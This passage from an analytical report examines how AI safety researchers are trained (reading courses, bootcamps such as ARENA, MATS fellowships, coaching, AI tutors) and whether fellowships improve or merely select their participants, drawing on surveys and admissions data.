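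Critics and defenders of PhDs partly agree. Gleave says most roles in AI safety don't require a PhD, and the essay defending PhDs on any timeline calls it a mistake to start one before checking whether it's possible to enter the field directly. The case for long training is strongest for people who want to lead research, can work on alignment from the start and have found a good supervisor. It also depends on what they practise, since a student who spends five years mostly building software for a supervisor's ideas would graduate with the skills that AI agents are taking over first and little practice in choosing a problem.

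## Teaching more people with less mentor time

Becoming an independent researcher takes years, but a senior researcher doesn't have to be present for all of that time. A newcomer can learn how a language model works from a textbook, and someone with no research record can notice that a project has fallen three weeks behind. If help that doesn't require a senior researcher covers most of what trainees need, the field can train many more people without finding more mentors.

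### Reading courses

The cheapest format is a reading list with a discussion group. AI Safety Fundamentals began that way in Cambridge, with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. In 2022 its alignment course accepted 342 of 450 applicants and cost £440 per student. The course had no mentors, and Ngo had to write the curriculum only once, but every group needed a discussion leader. The organisers didn't have enough of them and ended up sending last-minute messages to people they knew.

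BlueDot Impact, which according to its *Who we are* started in Cambridge in August 2022, now runs the courses. It hired discussion leaders half-time or full-time after testing each in a mock session, and each leads five to ten courses. BlueDot also automated most of the administration, so logistics that had occupied one employee full time for three months now take about a fifth of a person's time.

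BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then spend two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. They study how companies train models on human ratings, how researchers examine a model's internals, and how they test for dangerous behaviour. The course also covers control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned model could do, and ways of supervising models whose work people can't easily check. The calls take 12 hours of the facilitator's time per group, or about an hour and a half per participant, whereas the median MATS fellow talks to a mentor for 20 hours.

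Many people who start such courses don't finish them, but BlueDot has made some progress on this without using more experts. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reviewed an earlier, longer version that ended with a 20-hour project. Several participants found the sixth session, on models' internals, very hard. Two thirds of participants attended the eighth session, and half submitted a project, compared with 36% in the previous run and 17% in February 2023.

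Jones wasn't certain why more people finished, but thought it was probably because BlueDot had changed how it ran the projects. Participants stayed in the same group throughout and set themselves weekly goals. BlueDot gave them templates for the proposal and write-up, and examples of good past projects. Many participants said the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability, which beginners can evidently provide for one another.

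Classmates were less help with the research itself, because they were often working on other subjects and couldn't say much about each other's projects. People who got stuck on code wanted technical guidance that the course didn't offer. Participants learned the main ideas very well, but Jones judged that most had improved from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones. He based this mainly on their projects, and 20 hours is very little time to develop research taste.

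BlueDot used public profiles and a survey to find out what the 2022 participants went on to do. It judged that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full time two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes most of them would be working elsewhere without the course. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which comes to £7,500 for each of those 20. That is a good price if they did enter the field because of the course, but BlueDot had no comparison group to test this.

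BlueDot Impact's recent claims are harder to use. It advertises that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but doesn't define the term or explain how it calculated the figure. It also says that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, so the 25% can't describe everyone BlueDot has taught unless most of the people who got such roles have since left them. The two statements may cover different groups of graduates.

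### Bootcamps

Someone who has read about language models may still be unable to build one. Redwood Research tried to fix this in 2022 with MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which brought programmers to Berkeley to learn by writing models from scratch. Its successor in London, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), has run eight times, most recently in May and June 2026.

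Each day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs and message a teaching assistant when they get stuck. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form, and software uses their answers to match people who work well together. The table lists what each week of the latest run covered. It also shows ARENA's figures for participants' average ratings of their own ability out of ten and their estimates of how long the same material would have taken them to learn alone.

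| Week | What participants do | Self-rating before | Self-rating after | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Learn the basics of neural networks and the software for training them | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| 2 | Build a small language model and repeat published work on models' internals | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | Train models by trial and error, and on human feedback | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
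| 4 | Design safety tests and build an AI agent | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| 5 | Do a short project and plan their next job | – | – | – |

ARENA needs little of senior researchers' time. In 2026 its regular staff were two organisers and four teaching assistants, some of whom came only for part of the course. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute gave talks to the whole group. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and works at DeepMind, wrote a new chapter of exercises that later groups can reuse.

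Even so, ARENA is about as hard to get into as MATS. It had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. Its report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but 35 is more plausible because eight people withdrew beforehand and 27 started. On that figure, 6% of applicants got an offer. Twelve of those who finished had a PhD or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA says it isn't meant for complete beginners. ML4Good, which runs shorter camps, expects applicants to have taken at least a first step, such as a BlueDot course. In September 2026 its technical camps in Britain and France lasted nine days, with about 20 people each.

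Money may be one reason ARENA stays small. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895, or about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants in the fourth run if it paid only for that run. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a second grant of £817,200, or about £9,700 for each of the 84 people in the fifth, sixth and seventh runs if it paid only for those. Open Philanthropy doesn't say which runs the grants covered, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a place costs around 20 times as much as one on the 2022 reading course. ARENA provides housing and a desk in a shared London office as well as teaching.

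Participants thought the material from the four taught weeks would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn on their own. Saving five or six weeks makes little difference when training a supervisor takes years. In the earlier growth model, with three trainees per supervisor and four years of training, the saving would raise the growth in supervisors from 17.4% to 17.9% a year. The larger benefit may be that people do the work at all. One participant said that ARENA hadn't taught the material much faster than self-study, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

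It is hard to say how much ARENA helps people's careers. On the last day of the summer 2026 run, six of the 26 participants had a full-time job in the field starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of them said this was because of ARENA. In the run that ended in February 2026, ARENA found that four of 29 participants were being considered for jobs, one of them because of the course. So of the 55 people who finished in 2026, three had an application in progress that they credited to the course. The last day is too early to judge, and ARENA says former participants have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs, Apollo Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. For many of them, the bootcamp was probably one step before a mentored fellowship.

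The fourth week was the least popular. Only one participant chose it as the best part of the course, and people estimated that it saved them very little time. They complained that the exercises gave them less immediate feedback, and some wanted to know what makes one safety test better than another. An exercise sheet can teach people to write a program that trains a model, because the program either works or doesn't, but participants wanted somebody to explain how to judge whether a safety test measures anything important.

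### Groups of fellows under one mentor

A fellowship needs mentors, but each mentor can teach several fellows. MATS calls the fellows who work under one mentor a stream. If three fellows in a stream work on related questions, the mentor can explain a method to all of them at once, and a fellow who understands it can help the others. The fellows also see the mentor criticise projects besides their own, which gives them more practice at predicting what the mentor will say.

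The saving gets smaller as the group grows. When MATS was short of money in summer 2023, it didn't give its best mentors as many fellows as they would take, because it reasoned that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Mentors also used their time differently. About half of fellows said their mentors discussed only the broad outline of a project, while the other half had mentors who went into the details. The mentors who went into detail didn't consistently spend more hours with their fellows, so a programme can't tell from hours alone what kind of help people are getting.

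Another method is to train many people and give only some of them a mentor. For example, Neel Nanda trained 30 people remotely for a month and then kept ten. Mentoring the other 20 individually for two hours a week over ten weeks would have taken 400 hours. If Nanda had spent half an hour on the work of each of the 15 pairs in the final sprint, choosing among them would have taken seven and a half hours. The drawback is that the other 20 spent a month training without getting a mentor, although they kept what they had learned and some may have used it to get in elsewhere.

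MATS had used training in this way on a smaller scale the summer before. Of the 69 people who began the training phase, 60 continued to the research phase, because two mentors made a second selection between the phases. MATS still thought afterwards that some of the 60 were unlikely to do enough good alignment research to justify mentoring them, and that it could have found this out earlier. The common part of the training was a course of four discussion sessions on alignment. About a quarter of fellows attended none of them, probably because many mentors had set their own reading and some had told their fellows to give the course a low priority.

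### Research managers

In summer 2023, 61% of MATS fellows said that at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. The other 39% got more from other fellows and the researchers they met in Berkeley, although many of them rated their mentor highly. Fellows who already knew people in the field tended to give their mentor more of the credit, perhaps because they needed fewer introductions.

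MATS also employed five coaches that summer, and 49 of the 60 fellows used them. A coach might help a fellow choose between two projects, plan the coming week or prepare for a meeting with the mentor. This coaching grew into what MATS now calls research management. Fellows who used the coaches estimated that they gained an average of 22 productive hours over eight weeks. The median was only eight hours, so a few people must have reported very large gains. The answers added up to 658 hours, so about 30 people replied.

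A gain of eight hours in eight weeks only equals the time spent in one hour of coaching a week. MATS didn't say whether fellows had subtracted their coaching meetings, or how many each had attended, so the typical fellow may have gained very little time. Fellows' answers were just as uneven when they were asked what grant they would have accepted instead of the coaching. The average was $3,705 and the median was $750. One person said $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo.

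Answers like these are good evidence that somebody found a service useful. A fellow knows whether a conversation helped with a decision, and can compare the coach with the mentor because both helped in the same weeks. But fellows can't observe the summer they would have had without a coach, so the 22 hours are an average of guesses. Some answers were also inconsistent or implausible. One fellow reported knowing 30 professionals they could ask for advice at the start of the summer and only 20 at the end, and another reported that the programme's welfare support had improved their mental health by 1,000%. MATS similarly warns that its 2025 alumni survey, in which 123 people said what the programme had done for them, collected opinions rather than controlled estimates.

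Productive hours don't measure whether a research question is worth pursuing. A coach can help a fellow work efficiently for two months on a question that a mentor would have rejected in the first week, and the fellow would still report those hours as a gain.

The better argument for coaches is that fellows could not have got the same help from their mentors. Of the fellows who used the coaches, 55% thought their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't give them more time if they asked. For these fellows, a coach could be worth having even if a mentor would have been better.

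At first the coaches told mentors nothing, so that a fellow could admit to a problem without damaging a reference. MATS came to think the drawbacks of this were too great. From the following winter it offered most mentors help with managing projects, and coaches passed on summaries of each fellow's progress and difficulties if the fellow agreed. A mentor who has read the summary doesn't need to spend a half-hour meeting finding out what happened that week. But a struggling fellow has a reason to hide the problem from the person best placed to help.

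AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026*, a newer programme, gives research managers a larger role. Fellows work remotely and full-time for eight weeks, and a research manager works alongside each team every day. The alignment team at AE Studio, a technology company, sets the direction. This lets a few senior people choose questions for many fellows and leave the daily supervision to others. Fellows get plenty of help carrying out a project, but probably less practice finding one.

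### Refine, a programme without specialist mentors

Most programmes ration mentors because they are scarce. Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI company Conjecture, thought mentors also limited the ideas newcomers could come up with. He worked on conceptual alignment, which relies more on argument and theory than on experiments. Nearly everyone who entered that area learned it from an established researcher and, in Shimi's view, absorbed that person's assumptions about what the problem was. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes Refine, the programme he set up that year to produce researchers with their own, radically different ideas.

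Refine paid five people for three months with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Shimi replaced the specialist mentor with what he called a generalist mentor, someone who could see the merits and faults of almost any approach without promoting one of their own, and he filled the role himself. This would also spare the few conceptual researchers from having to mentor.

The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and different ways of thinking about alignment. In the other ten, each participant repeatedly worked out an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked for its hidden assumptions, interesting parts and limits. If the discussion raised something to pursue, the participant did that next; otherwise they wrote up what they had and started on another idea. Five established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of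 the results.

Shimi concluded in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that the programme had achieved its aim with none of the five participants. Two were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had moved to helping the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most of them to contribute to the field eventually.

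He blamed the way he had run it. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in AI safety already read, so he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant was weak in at least one trait that he now thought essential, such as the ability to generate ideas or tolerate the hardships of working alone. The teaching had also relied too much on discussion. He wished he had begun with exercises, a quick tour of existing research and a determined search for flaws in it. He thought participants who understood the problem from the start would have needed much less help to make their ideas relevant.

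Shimi did not run a second cohort, because doing it properly would have taken more work and he thought MATS was training conceptual researchers well. He had also come to doubt the aim of training people to find new approaches, since it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation, and he had his own ideas about that. He concluded that he was worse at building up the field than almost anyone else he knew who did it, and went back to research.

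One reader who had talked to Shimi about the programme thought he was too hard on it. The reader argued that even a perfect programme would rarely produce a new research direction, and that three months was clearly too short. Some leniency is reasonable, because even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of success, which would be remarkable, a group of five would still produce no successes about a third of the time.

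Refine is therefore weak evidence on whether newcomers can do without a specialist. Shimi didn't list the lack of one among the causes, and he had no similar group with specialist mentors for comparison. The programme also used more senior attention than it seemed to. One experienced researcher guided five people for three months, a heavier load than most MATS mentors take on, and Refine stopped partly because he found a better use for his time. Generalists who can judge almost any approach to alignment are presumably at least as rare as specialists who can judge one.

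### AI tools as tutors

Newcomers ask for a lot of help that needs neither a generalist nor a specialist. After summer 2023, MATS noticed a gap in technical support. Its coaches didn't debug code, teach fellows to use software libraries or answer questions about machine learning, and mentors did so only sometimes. A year later, the BlueDot participants who got stuck on their projects made a similar complaint.

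AI tools are now good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering for a research project, and agents that can do that can presumably find the error in a beginner's training script. Programmes have begun to adjust. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post called "Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project". Vibe-coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. More teaching on how to work with coding agents was one of the most frequent requests from ARENA's participants.

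No programme seems to have published a trial comparing newcomers taught by an AI tutor with those taught by a human. ARENA's surveys offer at most a hint that better tools are making self-study easier. Participants in autumn 2025 thought they would need 3.5 weeks to learn the material on models' internals by themselves. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks the following winter and 2.4 weeks in summer 2026. But between the last two runs the estimate for the basics rose from 1.6 to 2.6 weeks, and the total hardly changed. The groups had different backgrounds, which could easily explain both changes.

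ARENA could run a proper test fairly cheaply by asking a random half of its pairs to consult an AI tutor before calling a teaching assistant, then having everyone build something unaided at the end of the week. The unaided task matters because people who use a tool to finish the exercises may not get any better at them.

A trial of that sort would cover only technical skills. It is more doubtful that an AI tutor can teach research taste, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment showed so little of it, even when AI reviewers criticised their drafts. A newcomer with a similar reviewer could get a long list of objections within a minute and still not learn that the project should stop. An AI tutor could help more by asking the newcomer to predict a result before running the experiment, because the newcomer could then use the actual result to correct their judgement.

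### What still takes a mentor

Courses, bootcamps and AI tools can now teach most of the technical basics, and coaches and fellow trainees can provide much of the help people need to make plans and keep to them. Choosing a problem has proved much harder to hand over. Halfway through the research phase in summer 2023, every MATS fellow wrote a plan that named a danger from AI, explained how their research would reduce it and set out the steps. The average mark was 74 out of 100, and fellows lost most of their marks on the danger and on how their research would reduce it. Some had neglected the exercise because they already had funding or their mentor had told them to concentrate on research, but others who put in more effort may have had the same difficulty.

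At the end of the summer the fellows rated how much they had improved, with 1 meaning not at all. They gave themselves 7.2 for technical skill, 6.9 for adjusting the direction of their research and 5.9 for explaining how it would make AI safer. They had mentors, coaches and workshops, so it is difficult to teach someone in two months to choose a problem, even with a mentor. Many mentors supply the problem themselves instead. A list of open questions can do the same for any number of readers without extra work for each one, but somebody with good judgement has to keep it up to date. ARENA finds that methods can become obsolete within months.

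Programmes that use less mentor time also struggle to provide references. BlueDot looks out for promising participants and introduces them to employers and fellowships. However, its facilitators see each person for 12 hours in a group of about nine, which is enough to notice who has read the material and thinks clearly, but gives an employer little evidence of whether that person can rescue a failing project alone. MATS had seven former fellows and a staff member mark the research plans, then decided whose work to extend based on those marks, the mentor's endorsement and whether an outside funder had backed the project.

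A research manager who talks to a fellow every week may know better than the mentor whether the fellow works steadily and responds well to setbacks. Employers could make more use of this knowledge, especially since they complain that they learn little about a fellow's independence from references. They would still want a researcher's opinion of the research, but a mentor who leaves the details to a coach and the debugging to an AI agent sees less of how the fellow works and has less to put in the reference.

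## Whether fellowships improve researchers or only select them

Fellowships such as MATS and Pivotal accept only a few per cent of applicants. People who get in are able and determined, and many would do well whatever they did next. A fellowship that taught them nothing could still have alumni with published papers and jobs at good organisations. Programmes usually report how well their former fellows have done, but a funder can't tell from this whether the money and mentor time achieved anything.

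### The counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened to its participants and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from similar people who didn't take part.

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship that costs $40,000 each, and 80 of them are working in AI safety two years later.

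| Fellows who would have entered the field anyway | Researchers added by the fellowship | Cost of each added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | $800,000 |
| 50 | 30 | $133,000 |
| 20 | 60 | $67,000 |

The programme can advertise an 80% placement rate in every row. A funder who knew how many fellows would have entered the field anyway might close a programme that added five researchers and expand one that added 60.

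A fellowship may help its fellows more than it helps the field. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the fellowship has only changed who has the job. How often this happens depends on whether the field is short of jobs or of people qualified to fill them. If there are too few jobs, someone else would have filled nearly every one, and a fellowship adds few researchers however well it teaches. If employers are leaving jobs unfilled because they can't find people who need little supervision, a fellowship that trains such people adds almost one researcher for every fellow it places.

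A placement rate can also miss the benefit of starting work sooner. Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that the program doesn't have to be the only reason they get there. If a fellow would otherwise have found the same job a year later, the field gains a year of work, but a count of placements after two years would be the same with or without the fellowship.

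Selection can be useful in itself, because employers who trust a programme's choices spend less time searching. But if selection were all a fellowship provided, a four-week work trial could probably identify good researchers for less money.

### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed its alumni, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment. About 85 people didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the share of all surveyed alumni doing so would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%.

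MATS also asked alumni what difference the programme had made. 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made a publication much better.

The 78% is hard to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that the paper would never have existed can honestly answer "possibly". The answers about speed are also hard to interpret, because people who think a paper would never have existed can't say how much sooner it appeared.

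In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. One critic took this as a sign that MATS attracts people motivated enough to enter the field anyway. That may be true, but someone willing to work unpaid to get a mentor might not have found one elsewhere.

Individual cases can be more convincing, because founders usually know how they met their colleagues and got their first grant. Kidd cites Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. He also quotes Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus, who thought the group's line of research would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later without MATS. But Kidd chose these examples because they were favourable, and two cases are weak evidence about the typical fellow.

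In MATS's published 2025 alumni survey, alumni most often credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill (32 mentions). Next came a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and support from MATS staff (13). According to the accompanying commentary, connections and résumés dominated and people named skills less often, but that is true only if résumés, connections and references count together, with 75 mentions in all. A better résumé helps someone compete with other candidates, so some of what alumni value may add little to the field.

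The survey's employment figures are too doubtful to use. According to the table, about 95% of 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. Both figures can be true only if most respondents were counted in both groups.

### Where fellows go afterwards

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers nine fellowships, including some for policy and journalism. He collected 647 profiles and judged that about 80% of the fellows were still working in AI safety. He calls this result directional because he produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of AI safety work. People who have left the field also have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, where he found them. He estimated that about 30 of them worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

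His count of repeat fellowships is more reliable. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship he was studying and 72 had done one after it, so 13 had done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
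| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

These shares are probably too low. The profiles include people still in a fellowship, who have had no time to do another, and Clay notes that people often leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn.

Repeat fellowships make it harder to say which programme deserves credit. If someone goes from ERA to MATS and then to a job at Google DeepMind, both programmes can count the job. They may have done the second fellowship because the first taught too little, because there were no jobs, or simply because, as one reader suggested, changing fields takes some people six months instead of three.

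Other programmes report similar placement rates. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos reports 70%, or 58 of 83. Pivotal has had 129 alumni in seven cohorts and names many of their employers, but doesn't say what share stayed in the field. It also reports an average rating of 8.8 out of 10 from fellows, but sensibly warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

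Programmes with different subjects, lengths and mentors all report rates between 70% and 90%, which is slightly suspicious. They may be choosing from the same pool of committed people and changing them little, but loose definitions of work in AI safety could produce the same pattern.

### Fellowships at AI companies

More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. The company says over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. Fellows spend four months on experiments, choosing from projects that the company's researchers propose, and get about $15,000 a month for computing.

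Papers written during the fellowship are better evidence that it had an effect than papers alumni publish later, because a fellow working alone would seldom have had the same mentor, research question and computing budget. But the mentor might have done some of these projects anyway, perhaps with a new employee.

The hiring rate is harder to interpret because the fellowship also works as a four-month job trial. A company that tried out 100 people and kept the best 35 would end up with a strong group even if nobody had learned anything. But a fellowship can change careers just by letting an employer see the work of people who might otherwise never have got an interview. Anthropic says it cares more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and that fellows from physics and cybersecurity have done well.

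Less evidence is available for other fellowships. Astra, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, has published no comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned down. OpenAI's pilot is too recent to have results.

### How well applications predict performance

If fellowships mostly select people, their value depends largely on how well they select. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the unsigned May 2026 analysis that also supplied the admissions figures. It appears to be based on MATS's own records, and its references to "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did part of the work. Its summaries sometimes contradict its tables, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

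Applicants to three cohorts took the same coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of the fellows' skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds education and relevant experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical ability and motivation.

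| Cohort | Chance that a successful applicant had outscored an unsuccessful one on the coding test | Correlation of coding test with mentors' ratings | Variance in ratings explained by application features | Same, adjusted for number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% | 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% | 12% |

People who did well on the coding test were clearly more likely to get in, since a test that didn't predict admission would give 50% in the first column of figures. Among the fellows, mentors didn't rate the high scorers any higher than the rest. The correlation between test scores and mentor ratings averages about −0.09 over the three cohorts, and the true value plausibly lies between −0.23 and +0.05.

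The summary of the wider comparison puts the variance explained at under 25%, but the table has 34% and 26% for the later cohorts. Those two figures overstate how well the application predicts outcomes, because with about 60 fellows and nine features, random numbers would explain around 15% of the variance by chance. The winter 2024–25 analysis seems to have used five features, for which random numbers would have explained 9%, slightly more than the real features did. The adjusted figures correct for this.

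References predict mentors' ratings little better, although employers rely on them heavily. In winter 2026, mentors gave fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that knowing about such a referee did not improve the prediction once the reviewers' scores were taken into account. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. With only 86 fellows, differences of this size could be chance.

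Mentors' ratings are a weak measure of performance. Mentors rate people they chose, and MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the four separate ratings. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Kidd has said that mentors' ratings consistently rose, though he may have been thinking of earlier cohorts. Later fellows could also be better without getting higher ratings, if mentors came to expect more.

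Reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans, another measure of success, correlated only weakly with the mentors' ratings. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.06 over the three cohorts. The grades also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published. If who counts as successful depends on whether we use mentors' ratings, reviewers' grades or publication records, no application could predict all three.

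MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications predicted later publications somewhat better. About three times in four, a model using application data would score a fellow who later published above one who didn't, though the model was fitted to the same results it was predicting. Earlier publications were the best predictor in the later cohorts, which is consistent with fellowships choosing people who would have published anyway, but fellowships might also help all fellows publish more.

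Experienced researchers also misjudge newcomers. One senior researcher compared first and later impressions of 60 juniors on a ten-point scale. The average barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The two who turned out best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a researcher who later worked at Redwood Research recalls being rejected twice for OpenAI internships without an interview.

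### Why a useful test can look useless

The weak correlations don't prove that MATS chooses badly, because mentors rated only the people who got in. When a programme admits only people with high scores, their scores differ little, so it is hard to see whether the scores matter. This problem is called restriction of range.

Selection on several qualities at once makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher's performance is the sum of coding skill and research judgement, each scored from 1 to 3, and all nine combinations are equally common among applicants. In the whole pool, each extra point of coding skill raises average performance by one point. A programme that requires a total of at least five accepts three combinations of coding and judgement scores: (3, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 3). If the applicants with top marks in both take jobs instead, the remaining fellows all have a total of five,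 so their coding scores differ but don't predict their performance, even though coding skill makes up half of it.

A reader of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* gave a simpler example from the NBA, where height has little to do with players' pay, but teams are still right to look for tall people.

The overall scores that MATS gave applicants for experimental research in summer 2026 show some sign of this. In the whole pool, an applicant whom a mentor wanted had outscored one whom no mentor wanted 82% of the time. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, by MATS, puts the figure at 68% among applicants who had passed MATS's cut-off. Part of the drop is automatic, since mentors never saw the applicants below the cut-off and couldn't choose them.

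A better check used a five-hour research engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI designed independently. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares 87 applicants' results on that test with their MATS scores and finds a correlation of 0.05, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation, 0.15. Most of these applicants never got a place with the group that set the test, so they were a more varied group than fellows, but all had passed the MATS cut-off.

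So MATS's scores seem to help little in ranking strong applicants. They may still identify weak ones, but nobody has tested this, because the people with the lowest scores never got the chance to do the work.

Admitting nearly everyone is one way to avoid restriction of range. The Yale group ran a student discussion programme on effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. It compared interview scores with how involved people later became, and found no relation in four cohorts. In two of them it had admitted most of the 22 people it interviewed, which makes restriction of range a less likely explanation. The samples were tiny, though, and for one of these two cohorts the true correlation could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0.66. The group decided that the scores weren't worth the effort and admitted everyone it interviewed the next autumn. A discussion programme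 can easily take an extra student, but a fellowship would have to find each one a mentor.

### Selection for MD-PhD programmes

Medical schools have a similar problem choosing students for MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research and take about eight years. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (2025), studied 4,659 alumni of 80 American programmes. They tried to predict who finished within eight years, who worked somewhere that does research, and who spent at least half their time on research. Grades, admission test scores, years between college and the programme, age and demographic data predicted none of these, separately or together. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores didn't help.

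The admissions committees' own judgement did no better. Brass and colleagues also had the overall scores that committees gave 593 students at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine after reading their applications and interviewing them. The scores didn't help to predict which 70 students would drop out or how much the others would publish.

Everyone in the study had been admitted, so restriction of range applies here too. It may apply less to grades, which varied widely, although students admitted with poor grades presumably had other strengths.

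Among 255 people from the two universities who had finished all their training, the papers they published as students didn't predict whether they ended up in a research workplace, though a sample of that size could miss a moderate effect. Nobody has shown that a paper is a sign that a research career is under way, though fellowships often treat it as one.

### Following people who narrowly missed a place

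If selectors can barely rank applicants near the cut-off, people who just missed a place should be much like those who just got one. Evaluators can compare these groups using regression discontinuity, a method that plots later outcomes against application scores and looks for a jump at the cut-off. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, so a jump suggests the programme made a difference. Researchers have used the method to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator.

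The score that applicants needed in summer 2026 before they could apply to particular mentors is a poor cut-off for comparing applicants. Mentors almost never wanted the people who had barely passed, according to MATS, so applicants just above and just below the line had nearly the same chance of becoming fellows, and comparing them would show almost nothing.

The mentors' ranked lists are more useful. Of the 189 people on them for summer 2026, 63 got no offer even though a mentor would have accepted them. MATS could compare these 63 with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers. If 80% of the fellows were working in the field 18 months later, this comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 22 percentage points. It could easily miss a ten-point effect. Adjusting for the remaining differences in rank would require more people. Smaller programmes would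 have to pool their data.

Such a study would be cheap, since programmes already have the scores, and jobs and publications are mostly public. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data this way.

Some of the people who missed out would apply again and get in later. About a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved without the fellowship, or perhaps only the strongest tried again. Others who missed out would join a different fellowship. The comparison would therefore measure how much more MATS helps than the next best option, and that difference could be small even if fellowships in general help researchers a great deal.

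No AI safety programme seems to have published such a comparison. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 such programmes in 2026 found no comparison groups, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomised trials. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated the impact of MATS in detail several times, but it has never published the results. ML4Good has said it aims to include a comparison for its next cohort.

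A training programme in effective altruism surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, and 14 replied. Ten of them had done nothing comparable instead, and as a group they scored 40% lower than the participants on the organisers' own measure of career value. But the participants had ranked higher when they applied, and more than half of the rejected applicants surveyed didn't reply.

### Lotteries among near-equal candidates

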